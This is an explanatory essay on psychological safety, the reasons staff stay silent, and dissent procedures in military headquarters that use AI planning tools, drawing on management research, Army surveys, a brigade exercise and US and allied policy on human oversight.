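# Psychological Safety and Procedures for Staff Dissent from AI Recommendations in Military Headquarters

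## Psychological safety, voice and the problem of staff dissent

Psychological safety is the shared belief among members of a team that they can safely take interpersonal risks, such as disagreeing or admitting a mistake. Management researchers developed the idea mostly by studying factories, offices and hospitals. It matters in armed forces because a staff of specialists does most of the analysis behind a commander's plan, and the commander depends on what those specialists are willing to say.

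Headquarters have started to bring AI systems into this work, and some officers want the systems to propose and rank plans. Those who write the safeguards generally count on a human to object when a recommendation is wrong. Objecting can take the form of voice, which means telling someone with the power to act about a problem, doubt or idea without being obliged to. Silence means knowingly keeping back a relevant problem, doubt or idea, so an officer who never noticed the problem is not silent in this sense. A dissent procedure is a formal rule that gives staff a time, a form or a person for objecting to a recommendation. For instance, every section chief might have to name a plan's weakest point before the commander approves it. Such a rule is easy to write, but it is much less clear that officers who fear their commander will use it.

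### How a staff plans and a commander chooses

A US Army brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, plans by a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. The staff receives a mission from the headquarters above, then analyses what the order requires and forbids, what the enemy and the ground allow, and how much time there is. In the third step it develops courses of action, the candidate plans that it will compare for the commander. Each one sets out who moves where, in what order and with what support. Planners screen the candidates as they develop them, partly for feasibility, which means whether the unit has enough fuel and time, and the roads, to carry out the plan.

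The fourth step is a wargame, in which the staff talks through each candidate plan move by move while an officer plays the enemy. The staff then scores the plans against criteria such as speed, simplicity or risk, and recommends one. The commander approves it, changes it or sends the staff back to work. Orders follow once the commander has settled on a plan. Joint staffs, which combine several services, follow nearly the same steps.

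Army doctrine describes planning as driven by the commander and supported by the staff. The commander gives guidance early, so staff often know which way the decision is leaning long before the courses of action are scored, and this puts pressure on anyone with an objection. The preferred option is the course of action that staff know or believe the commander favours before they finish their analysis. Objectors are also under time pressure because the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule gives a headquarters a third of the available planning time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. An objection late in the cycle therefore takes hours that battalions need for their own preparation.

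### One brigade's use of AI

The best-documented recent case comes from the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which used AI tools in an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana in April 2026. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the brigade's staff, described the exercise for West Point's Modern War Institute. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in roughly 23 hours each, which the captains call well ahead of what most brigades manage there. In the twelfth hour of one cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed what was said. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The staff also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, draft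 timelines, and generate awkward questions about the plan, which the executive officer took into a staff meeting.

The plans officer built the courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer instead of having the AI write them, and the captains call this the most important finding of the exercise. They think an officer cannot delegate intent, risk or the choice of the main effort to a machine. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade, gave reporters a more technical reason, that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). He did think AI could help test courses of action before a fight.

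The case is therefore evidence about AI in the work around the decision, and it provides little evidence about how a staff behaves when a machine recommends a plan. It does show that the tools make mistakes worth objecting to. The captains list wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), control measures that did not exist in the original order, and time-and-distance calculations wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline. They may be right, but their account as participants can include only errors that somebody caught and mentioned, so it would omit any that an officer saw and let pass. Correcting the listed errors also carried little social risk, since nobody's standing depends on a unit designation in a machine's draft.

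Other officers would go further than this brigade did. Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, argue that staffs should use AI to generate courses of action, play the enemy in wargames and help compare the options, because human planners are limited by their own experience and by slow manual methods. In one arrangement they describe, humans and an AI tool decide independently and someone then combines the results, which in effect makes the tool a voting member of the group. The article expressly leaves out trust and transparency requirements, and it offers no guidance to a staff officer who thinks the tool is wrong.

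### An invented planning cell

In an invented example, twelve officers in a planning cell have developed three plans, A, B and C, for getting a force across a river. An AI system recommends plan B. The commander has favoured B from the start, and all twelve know it. Just before the briefing, a logistics major sees that B relies on an outdated bridge rating and assumes a load the bridge can no longer carry.

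The other eleven may not have looked. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough to notice its errors, and experimenters have studied it separately. The major, however, has noticed. If the major now says nothing, that is silence, which has at least two distinct causes. One is fear of reprisal, an unfavourable personnel action, such as a poor evaluation, taken because someone spoke up. The other is futility, the expectation that speaking up will change nothing. A rule that protects careers helps an officer who is afraid a great deal, but it doesn't help one who thinks the commander has stopped listening.

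It also matters whom the major would be telling. The twelve may be at ease with one another, so that the major mentions the bridge to a colleague, who agrees it is a worry, but neither tells the commander. Psychological safety is a belief about the team, whereas speaking-up climate is what members of a unit expect to happen to someone who raises a problem with a superior. A cell can have psychological safety without a good speaking-up climate, and a survey that asks officers only about their immediate colleagues would not detect this.

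### Where the idea comes from, and what it is not

Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis brought psychological safety into organisational research in 1965, in a book on changing people and organisations through group methods. They thought people would not give up old habits while they felt threatened. As Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) recount in *Psychological Safety*, Schein and Bennis wanted a setting that "encourages provisional tries and which tolerates failure without retaliation". William Kahn returned to the idea in 1990 to explain why some people throw themselves into their work and others hold back. He defined it as feeling able to show and employ one's self without fear of negative consequences to self-image, status or career. The inclusion of career makes his definition a good fit for armed forces, where a career is much of what an officer stands to lose.

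Both definitions concern what an individual feels. The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, applied the idea to teams, defining it as a belief that members share and usually take for granted.

Psychological safety is close to trust, but the two are usually distinguished, as Edmondson set out in a later paper, by who gives whom the benefit of the doubt. Trust is about whether I will give it to others, while psychological safety is about whether I expect them to give it to me when I take a risk. The major may trust the commander's competence and honesty completely and still expect a public reprimand for bringing up a bridge at the wrong moment. The two are harder to separate in data, and Edmondson conceded that her own survey could not conclusively distinguish psychological safety from related ideas, trust in particular.

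Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion. Soldiers value cohesion for good reasons, but disagreeing can be hard in a close-knit group. She pointed to Irving Janis's work on groupthink, in which loyalty to the group suppresses doubt. Members of a close-knit planning cell may be reluctant to raise doubts that would disrupt a briefing.

Of the things psychological safety is confused with, leniency probably worries commanders most. Edmondson ruled out any "careless sense of permissiveness", and an earlier study of hers shows why safety and strictness can go together. She asked hospital nurses what happened when they made a mistake with a drug. A nurse in one team said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, so nobody was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager. A nurse in another team at the same hospital said that people got put on trial. The stakes were high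 in both teams, but the nurses expected different consequences from reporting a mistake. Psychological safety does not guarantee ethical behaviour, however. Frazier and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearsall and Ellis in which teams with a strongly utilitarian outlook were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high.

### Edmondson's study of 51 teams

Edmondson did her 1999 study at a single company, an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees that she called Office Design Incorporated. She first observed eight team meetings and interviewed 17 people to check that what she wanted to measure existed there and to learn how employees talked about it. A member of one management team told her that people tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before they said what they thought. Military staffs can behave similarly when they converge on a preferred option.

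Edmondson then surveyed 53 teams, and 51 of them, with 427 members in total, responded. Most were ordinary functional teams of a manager and direct reports. The rest were self-managed teams, product development teams and project teams. Members rated their team's psychological safety on a seven-item scale, along with its learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions aloud. People who think well of their team tend to rate it favourably on everything, so she also asked 135 managers outside the teams, who received their work, to rate the teams' learning and performance. Finally, she went back to seven teams that had scored very high or very low on learning to see how they worked.

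Members of the same team largely agreed about how psychologically safe it was, but teams within the company differed considerably, with about 39 per cent of the variation in individual answers lying between teams. If headquarters are similar, an average across a whole division will hide the differences between planning cells, so the cell is the unit to study.

Psychological safety was closely related to learning behaviour. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was .80 when members rated their own learning and .60 when the outsiders rated it. The second figure is more believable because different people rated safety and learning. Edmondson then tested safety in a statistical model with three other possible predictors: the leader's coaching, the organisation's support for the team, and the team's confidence that it could do its job. Only safety still predicted learning.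 On this evidence, a staff can be capable and confident and still not hear bad news.

Psychological safety affected performance indirectly, through learning behaviour. Learning behaviour alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outsiders' ratings of team performance, and safety made no significant further contribution once Edmondson had controlled for learning. A shared belief among staff that it is safe to speak therefore helps a plan only if they raise their concerns.

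All of this comes from surveys taken at one time, and Edmondson says that such a design cannot demonstrate cause. At least three explanations fit the results. Safety may lead people to speak up and learn. Speaking up may produce safety, as members watch colleagues take a risk and come to no harm. Or something else, such as a good leader, may produce both. For someone designing a dissent procedure, the first explanation suggests working on the climate, the second getting people talking, and the third changing the commander. Edmondson expected the second process to operate alongside the first, with unpunished risks reinforcing safety over time. Members of one production team told her that a few years earlier, under a different structure and leader, they had blamed each other for everything. Climates do change, then, but her data could not show which of the changes in structure and leadership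 was responsible.

There are other reasons for caution. The study covered only one furniture company, and 51 teams is a small sample for the number of factors involved. Learning behaviour also includes much that is easier than dissent. Only two of the seven survey items on it concern open disagreement or speaking up to test assumptions. The others concern matters like seeking information from customers or setting time aside to improve a process.

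### How strong the link is

Many single studies of this kind have appeared since 1999, and Frazier and colleagues pooled them in a meta-analysis of 136 independent samples, with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They report each correlation both as the original studies measured it and after a correction for the unreliability of the questionnaires, which always raises it.

| What psychological safety goes with | Samples | Size | Correlation as measured | Corrected |
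|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour, individuals | 15 | 4,648 people | .48 | .62 |
| Information sharing, individuals | 19 | 3,427 people | .42 | .52 |
| Information sharing, groups | 9 | 644 groups | .41 | .50 |
| Voice, individuals | 8 | 4,758 people | .27 | .31 |

They had too few studies to give any figure for voice at the group level, the level at which Edmondson defines psychological safety.

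If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .31 between psychological safety and voice means that about 60 in every 100 people in the half of a sample that feels safer would also be in the more outspoken half. With no link, it would be 50. For information sharing, with a correlation of .52, it would be about 67. Both differences are real, though the one for voice is modest.

The gap between the two figures suggests that psychological safety may predict whether staff pass on a bridge rating when asked for logistics data (information sharing) better than whether they tell the commander that the preferred option will not work (voice). This comparison is tentative because the figures come from different sets of studies. The voice in those studies is also milder than the major's. Frazier and colleagues define it as discretionary suggestions for improving current work practices and policies.

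The figures may also be somewhat too high. Only 13 per cent of the correlations came from studies that used different people to rate safety and its supposed result. Across the whole collection, effects were 27 per cent larger where the same people answered everything at the same time than where researchers separated both the raters and the dates. Published studies gave a higher figure than unpublished ones (.35 against .26) for citizenship behaviour, the family of voluntary helpful acts that includes voice. The link also varies between settings by more than chance would produce, most of all for information sharing, so there is little reason to expect the average to hold in a particular headquarters. A person's sense of safety can also change over time. In a study that Frazier and colleagues cite, people's answers six weeks apart correlated at only .27, so a headquarters would need to survey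 its staff more than once.

The main question here is whether psychological safety is necessary or sufficient for outcomes such as these. Frazier and colleagues say this remains unclear after their meta-analysis, and they suggest that researchers use other statistical methods to find out.

### Two positions

On one view, a dissent procedure does not work until officers feel safe objecting. They judge the risk by how the commander treated the last person who objected, and a new standing order does not change that. Frightened officers will leave an objection form blank or write something harmless. The headquarters may then be worse off than before, because the commander has a written record that wrongly suggests the staff had no concerns. Edmondson's case studies lend this view some support. In a publications team that scored low on both safety and learning, a member said that the leader did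 not want to know if things were going badly, and members coped by keeping to themselves or planning to leave. Edmondson concluded that such teams are likely to stay stuck unless someone intervenes. If this view is right, reform should start with the commander, and the procedure can come later.

The rival view is that making objection a duty can itself make it safe. Speaking up is dangerous partly because it is voluntary. A major who raises the bridge unasked has visibly chosen to challenge the commander. If a rule obliges each section chief to name the weakest point of the recommended plan, the major who speaks is following an order, and the officer with nothing to report looks odd. Each objection that goes unpunished then makes the next one easier, which is the cycle Edmondson expected to find over time. The meta-analysis offers slight support for this view. Role clarity, meaning that people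 know what their job requires, correlates with psychological safety at .63 among individuals and .51 among groups, higher than good relations with the leader (.44 and .39). But these are only correlations, and a clear job description is much less than a duty to contradict one's commander. The captains of the 101st come closer to such a duty when they recommend that brigades name a validator for each type of AI-assisted product, though the validator's duty to check a product need not extend to opposing a commander's choice.

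Both positions look too strong in their strict forms. If people needed a safe climate before they would speak up, one would expect a stronger correlation than .31. By the same arithmetic as before, about 40 in every 100 people in the less safe half of a sample are in its more outspoken half. But the less safe half of an ordinary workforce may be far less frightened than the staff of a punitive commander. The teams in Edmondson's study averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale. A duty to object, meanwhile, covers the act of objecting but not everything about it. A commander who may not punish the major for speaking can still hold the major's tone, timing or supposed lack of team spirit against them later. The duty also does nothing about futility, because the commander can hear the major's objection and still send the column to the bridge.

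The disagreement is therefore about how afraid staff can be before a procedure stops working. If the invented cell adopts the rule and the commander behaves as before, the first view predicts that the major will write down a remark about fuel and the bridge will stay in the plan. The second predicts that the major will raise the bridge, perhaps grudgingly, and will do so more readily the next time. An observer cannot tell which has happened from the objection forms alone, because staff may leave a form blank either when the plan is sound or when they are frightened. The observer also needs a planted error, a known mistake that someone puts into a recommendation during an exercise to see who notices it and who says so.

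## What speaking up is expected to cost

A planted error shows whether an officer speaks, but only once the exercise is over. Anyone designing a dissent procedure has to predict it, and some simple arithmetic helps. Suppose the logistics major weighs what an objection might gain against what it might cost. The major speaks if

p × b > q × k

Here p is the major's own estimate of the chance that the commander will act on the objection, and b is what that would be worth to the major. The chance of a penalty is q, and k is how much the penalty would hurt, in the same units as b. The table sets b at 10 and k at 20, so the penalty counts twice as much as the benefit.

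| Situation | p | q | p × b | q × k | The major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 6 | stays silent |
| The commander listens more | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 | stays silent |
| The commander punishes less | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | has no reason to speak |
| Both change | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | speaks |

Raising p, the major's estimate of the chance that the commander will listen, is not always enough to make the major speak, and neither is lowering q, the major's estimate of the chance of a penalty. Because k is twice b, the major speaks only when p is more than twice q. If q is a half or more, even certainty that the commander will listen is not enough. If p is 0, the case of pure futility, no cut in q gives the major a reason to speak.

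The risk of speaking up can also change over time. Mary Gray, a personnel manager at a Texas credit union, recalled an employee who brought her a complaint on the last day of the job, the only time the employee felt safe raising it (UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009)). By then, speaking up carried almost no risk. Similarly, a colonel about to retire has far less to lose by dissenting than a major coming up for promotion.

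The numbers in the table are invented, but an assessor can roughly estimate real ones. To estimate p and q, the assessor can list the objections that staff made to the commander over the past year and count how many changed something and how many objectors later suffered for it. If two objections in ten changed a plan, p is about 0.2. With so few cases, it is safer to use a range. If p is 0.5 and q lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the expected loss runs from 2 to 6 against a gain of 5, so the prediction depends on q, which is the number to investigate further. The count omits objections that staff kept to themselves. The major also acts on what people in the cell believe happened to the last objector, which may differ from what did happen.

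Duty is the most important thing missing from this model. The value b is what a changed plan is worth to the major, which is far less than what the force loses if a column is stranded at a river. That loss affects the major's decision only as far as the major feels responsible for it. Adding a term d for duty to the left-hand side gives p × b + d > q × k, and in the first row of the table the major would speak if d were worth more than 4. A rule that obliges section chiefs to object works partly by raising d. Loyalty is harder to add, because it may lead one officer to warn the commander and another to spare the commander embarrassment. The model also ignores the consequences of staying silent, which include blame if the bridge fails and somebody learns that the major knew.

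### Why people keep quiet

The figures for p and q are beliefs, and researchers have asked employees about them. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. They asked each one about times when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior, and why. Thirty-four recalled such an occasion involving something they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work. Fifteen had kept quiet about the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, and nine about disagreeing with a company policy or decision, which is the category closest to the major's bridge.

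| Reason for silence | People, of 40 | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Others would label them negatively, as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 | q and k |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 11 | q and k |
| It would make no difference | 10 | p |
| Someone would retaliate or punish them | 9 | q and k |
| It would hurt or embarrass someone else | 8 | left out |

Most people gave more than one reason, so the rows overlap. Formal punishment still ranks only fourth, and a rule against reprisal addresses that reason but does little about the others. In this small group, futility was as common a reason as fear of punishment.

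Being labeled a troublemaker can do as much damage as punishment. Milliken and colleagues sketched how this might happen, in what they called speculative theory building. Coworkers take the person's next question as more trouble, begin to leave them out of discussions, and are slower to cooperate. The person's work and career then suffer. A staff officer's poor evaluation a year later might therefore be accurate, because the officer really is less effective, and an investigator looking for reprisal would find that the rater had reported the facts.

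The interviews also showed how people arrive at q. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had had a bad experience themselves, while others had only seen or heard about someone else's. One knew that a colleague had gone to the boss about the same matter and been rebuffed. In a planning cell, if the commander humiliates one objector, q could therefore rise for all twelve officers.

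The participants were 40 civilians who volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors and described their own motives from memory. Their answers are good evidence of which reasons exist, but weak evidence of how common each one is in a headquarters.

Some people who stay silent have not weighed anything. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, beginning with interviews at a large corporation and going on to surveys. They found that reluctance did not always feel like fear. In a passage that appears in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they wrote that voice can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". They identified five such beliefs, and a summary on the blog From the pages, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), gives them in shorthand. All five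 would apply to the major:

- The boss identifies with whatever someone criticises. The commander has favoured plan B from the start, so an attack on B may sound like an attack on the commander.
- Nobody should speak without solid data or a solution. The major has an outdated bridge rating and probably no time to get a new one.
- Nobody should go around the boss, so the major will not call the engineers at division.
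- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others, and the briefing is in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a career.

The beliefs helped to explain silence beyond what other factors explained, and they also help to explain why an officer might hold back under a commander who has never punished anybody. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes people absorbing self-protective beliefs from their dealings with authority over time, so the major's q may come from a battalion commander of ten years ago. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people who felt they had little power compared with others at work were more likely to hold back (NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*). Differences of power are unusually plain in a headquarters because everyone wears their rank.

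### How superiors treat people who object

Whether these beliefs are right depends on what superiors do. Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas, compared employees who challenged accepted practice with employees who supported it, in three studies that the Institute for PR summarises in *Upward Communication*. The first used data from the managers of 281 restaurants and their supervisors. Managers who spoke in support of existing practice got better performance ratings, and those who challenged it tended to get worse ones. A manager whose restaurant is doing badly may simply have more to complain about, which could explain the result without any penalty for speaking up.

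Burris's two experiments make this explanation less likely. In one, 45 MBA students and working professionals read about an employee and responded as the employee's manager. They judged a challenging employee less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer than a supportive one, and they were less willing to adopt the challenger's idea. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply the new music department of a small bookstore chain, and challenging voice again went with lower evaluations and less support for the suggestion. Challenging therefore brought a penalty, in the form of a lower evaluation, and also lowered p, because the idea was less welcome.

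These studies compare people who objected with people who spoke in support. The major's alternative is to say nothing, and a commander may rate a silent officer below an enthusiastic one. If so, objecting hurts the major's rating less than Burris's comparison implies. Troy Smith and colleagues came closer to the right comparison in two studies that NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes. They measured how far leaders empowered their subordinates. In China, 143 professionals taking MBAs and 266 of their employees, in 315 pairs, completed three surveys over six weeks. In the United States, 528 adults each read one of six descriptions of an employee, which varied the kind and amount of speaking up. In both studies, leaders were less willing to empower employees who raised challenges, because they saw those employees as a threat to their leadership.

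However, the researchers found that leaders did not feel threatened by a challenger who also helped them a great deal, for instance when their workload was heavy. A logistics major who found the commander extra fuel last month may therefore have a lower q than a newcomer with the same objection. Being close to the leader does not seem to have the same effect. Hurst and colleagues expected employees with strong relationships to their leaders to object more readily and get a better hearing, but neither turned out to be true (Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*). Both results can hold if a record of useful work protects the objector more than warmth does. Either way, officers without such a record most need a procedure.

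The kind of message also matters. Researchers call suggestions for improvement promotive voice, and warnings about harmful problems or practices prohibitive voice. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) pooled earlier studies and found that people who made more suggestions tended to have higher job performance, while people who gave more warnings tended to have lower performance. It also found that psychological safety relates differently to the two kinds of voice. The bridge example involves a warning, so the modest link that Frazier and colleagues found between psychological safety and voice may not hold for it.

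As in the restaurants, this does not prove that warnings cause low ratings. Poor performers may see more problems, or unhappy staff may mention more of them. But the pattern fits the experiments, so the major might get a better hearing by saying that B works if the heavy vehicles take another crossing than by saying that B fails. The risk is that the commander treats the change as optional and keeps the original route.

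*The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018), a study of West Point cadets by Elizabeth McClean and colleagues, supports the same conclusion, though it concerns peers. It examined how speaking up affects a person's status and later emergence as a leader. Cadets who proposed ideas gained status, men more than women, but cadets who pointed out problems did not. Cadets choosing whom to follow are in a different position from a colonel who writes evaluations, so the study is better evidence that the rewards for warnings are limited than for any particular value of q.

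Not every study finds a penalty. Burris et al. (2022) describe two lines of research, one in which supervisors reward voice as a helpful extra and another in which they retaliate against it. The difference may depend partly on what the manager notices. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013), in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, asked 7,578 employees of a restaurant chain and their 335 general managers how much each employee spoke up, and compared the answers with performance ratings and dismissals. Employees did well when both sides agreed that they spoke up a lot. They did badly when they rated their own speaking up higher than their manager did, and well when they rated it lower. An officer who hints, or who mentions the bridge to the deputy and assumes the word has gone up, may therefore be penalized even though the commander never got the message. It helps if a procedure requires the commander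 to acknowledge each objection, because then both sides agree that it happened.

Newton (2018) pointed out in *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice* that the usual measures, in which managers rate how often someone speaks up, treat a person who raises ten problems the same as a person who raises one problem ten times. Managers may ignore the person who repeats one problem, or may give in to make them stop. The major might have to mention the bridge more than once, and the usual ratings are little help in predicting the consequences of a second or third attempt.

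### What armed forces have measured

Armed forces have plenty of survey data on related matters but very little on dissent from a plan. The longest American series is the Center for Army Leadership's annual survey of sergeants through colonels. *Army Leader Development and Leadership* (Hinds and Steele, 2012) reports the 2010 results. Later results appear in *2014 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Hatfield and colleagues, 2015) and *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016). *Air Force Survey Shows One-Third of Respondents Fear Reprisal for Reporting Mistreatment* (Pawlyk, 2021) covers a survey of Air Force Materiel Command, which buys, tests and maintains equipment.

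| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army leadership | November–December 2010 | About 22,500 leaders | 24% believed honest mistakes were held against them | Mistakes |
| Army leadership | November–December 2014 | 16,795 uniformed leaders | 82% thought senior leaders would act on a reported ethical violation | Misconduct reports |
| Army leadership | October–December 2015 | 20,015 uniformed leaders | 75% for being allowed to learn from honest mistakes | Mistakes |
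| Air Force Materiel Command | November–December 2020 | About 14,000 airmen and civilians | 31% expected reprisal if they used the Equal Opportunity program | Misconduct reports |

None of these results measures dissent on plans. A person who reports discrimination accuses somebody of breaking a rule, and an office exists to receive the report. The major accuses nobody and has no such office, but implies in front of the staff that the commander's judgement is wrong. The major's q could therefore be higher or lower than 31 per cent. The questions about mistakes are even less relevant, because they concern what happens to people who get something wrong, and the major is worried about the consequences of raising a correct objection.

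The item in the Army series closest to the major's situation is about development. In 2015, 56 per cent of leaders said their immediate superior had developed them by involving them in decision-making or planning, and 61 per cent said their superior had done so by staying approachable for input and questions. Both figures are below the Center for Army Leadership's benchmark of 67 per cent. A superior who is approachable may still dislike an objection to a favoured plan.

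The 2010 figures look bleaker. Besides the 24 per cent, 30 per cent of leaders thought their unit had a zero-defect mentality, in which people expect punishment for any failed attempt at something new, and only 55 per cent said that seeking help within the unit was acceptable. But only 16.1 per cent of the people the Army invited took part. McIlvaine (2011), in *Survey suggests Army focus on improving leader development*, gave a sampling error of plus or minus 0.6 per cent, which accounts for chance variation in who was sampled but not for differences between those who answer and those who don't. Soldiers who think speaking up is futile may have skipped the survey, and soldiers with a grievance may have been especially keen to answer it.

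The Army figures do not reliably show a trend. The 2014 report gives 87 to 92 per cent for two questions together, on having latitude in one's duties and on learning from honest mistakes, and the 2015 report gives 75 per cent for the second. A real fall that large in a single year is unlikely. It is more likely that the two teams counted neutral answers differently. The 24 per cent who complained in 2010 cannot be compared with the 75 per cent who were content in 2015 either, because the remaining quarter in 2015 includes people who took no side. The Army figures are more than a decade old, and both they and the Air Force figure predate the removals of senior officers in 2025 and 2026.

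Across the years, higher-ranking people tended to see leadership more favourably, so a colonel who asks other colonels whether people feel free to object will probably get an overly positive answer.

The qualitative evidence is closer to the major's case. Noble (2025), in *The Spiral of Silence, Employee Silence, and Courageous Followership*, asked Air Force officers what kept them silent when the situation called for speaking up. Difficult leaders, the military structure, their own confidence and the possible consequences affected their willingness to speak. They also considered whether speaking up would work, which is a judgement about p. Some situations compelled them to speak whatever the consequences, so duty sometimes outweighs the other considerations. They would also speak if leaders encouraged it. The study identifies what officers consider, but it was not designed to measure how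 many stay silent.

Intelligence analysts, like headquarters staff, produce judgements that a senior person can reject. A consultant who worked with 15 teams at the US Defense Intelligence Agency over three years described its review process in the Ivey Business Journal. Reviewers tended to take any question about their critique as a challenge. Analysts grew reluctant to argue for their findings because an angry reviewer could hurt their careers, but senior analysts often took a failure to argue as a sign of inexperience. In the model's terms, silence also had a penalty, and analysts believed they could either give in or be insubordinate. The agency had brought the consultant in to help fix the problem, and the account includes no measurements, but it describes how a review process set up to catch errors made people less willing to discuss them.

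### Whether the fear exceeds the penalty

Some of this evidence suggests that people expect worse than they get. Milliken and colleagues argued that frightened people remember frightening examples more easily and so exaggerate the danger. Beliefs formed under an earlier boss may also be out of date. In the Army's 2010 survey, 24 per cent of leaders thought honest mistakes were held against them, but only 2 per cent of individual leaders were criticised for holding honest mistakes against the unit. People may be attributing to the institution a harshness that few of them see in any particular leader. They may also be reluctant to accuse an identifiable superior, even in a survey, in which case the 2 per cent figure is itself a result of fear.

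Burris, however, concluded from his experiments that employees who fear repercussions are not being paranoid. Smith and colleagues' results support him, since leaders in two countries were reluctant to empower those who challenged them. But both sets of studies measured ratings and willingness to empower. They did not show people losing jobs or promotions, which is what the nine interviewees who feared punishment had in mind. Staff could therefore be right that speaking up carries a penalty but wrong about its size.

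Observing people who have spoken up cannot show whether fear generally exceeds the penalty, because they are not a random selection. Officers tend to object when they think it is safe, often because they have a good record or a tolerant commander, so even if they come to no harm, the silent ones might not have been as safe. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the behaviour, but they use strangers who have no power over anyone's career. A proper test would record what officers expect before they object, get some to object who otherwise would not, and then follow their evaluations. None of the studies above did this. Their findings do not prove that fear generally exceeds the penalty, and it would be unwise to assume so for warnings, as opposed to suggestions.

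How a commander should respond to silence depends on whether officers are right about q. Suppose p is 0.5 and officers stay silent because they believe q is 0.3. If q is actually 0.1, the commander can get them to speak by showing them how past objectors have fared. If q is 0.3, that record will confirm their fears, so the commander has to stop the penalties before publicising it.

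## What changes when the recommendation comes from an AI

The studies of silence and its harms cover people who disagreed with other people. When an AI system recommends plan B, the logistics major who objects must also contradict a machine. This could change both p, the chance that the commander acts on an objection, and q, the chance of a penalty. Governments have written rules for military AI that rely on humans to catch its errors, but these rules give the major very little help.

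### What the rules require

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted by First Amendment Watch). Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or presents commanders with ranked courses of action. The system in the invented planning cell would therefore not be covered.

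That may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. Anyone relying on the directive should check whether the current text covers software that ranks plans. The memorandum also calls for a curriculum, due in early October, to teach relevant personnel what AI can and cannot do. Commanders remain accountable, but the sentence that says so refers to obligations about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, none of which a faulty river crossing involves. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Users may therefore have more errors to find themselves. Under its closing provisions, the memorandum creates no right that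 anyone can enforce against the government.

The international texts concentrate on training and control. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had endorsed a Political Declaration on military AI. Its clause on training, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), asks states to make sure users understand a system's limits well enough to reduce automation bias. NATO's 2021 principles call for people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles call for clear human responsibility and defined means of control.

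The power to switch off a faulty system helps whoever controls that system. The major does not control the planning tool, which may be working as designed when it recommends B based on an outdated bridge rating. The major can object, but only the commander can reject the recommendation. None of these texts protects a subordinate who objects, so an officer whose career suffered for it would have to rely on general rules about reprisal.

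A revised American doctrine on targeting may also change the consequences of silence. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions and foresees systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. When a human must start an action, silence prevents it, but an action started by AI goes ahead unless somebody objects, so an officer who hesitates has in effect agreed. The doctrine also warns against excessive reliance on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. Although the doctrine concerns targeting, a planning staff could create the same arrangement without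 any doctrine if it treats the machine's ranking as approved unless someone objects.

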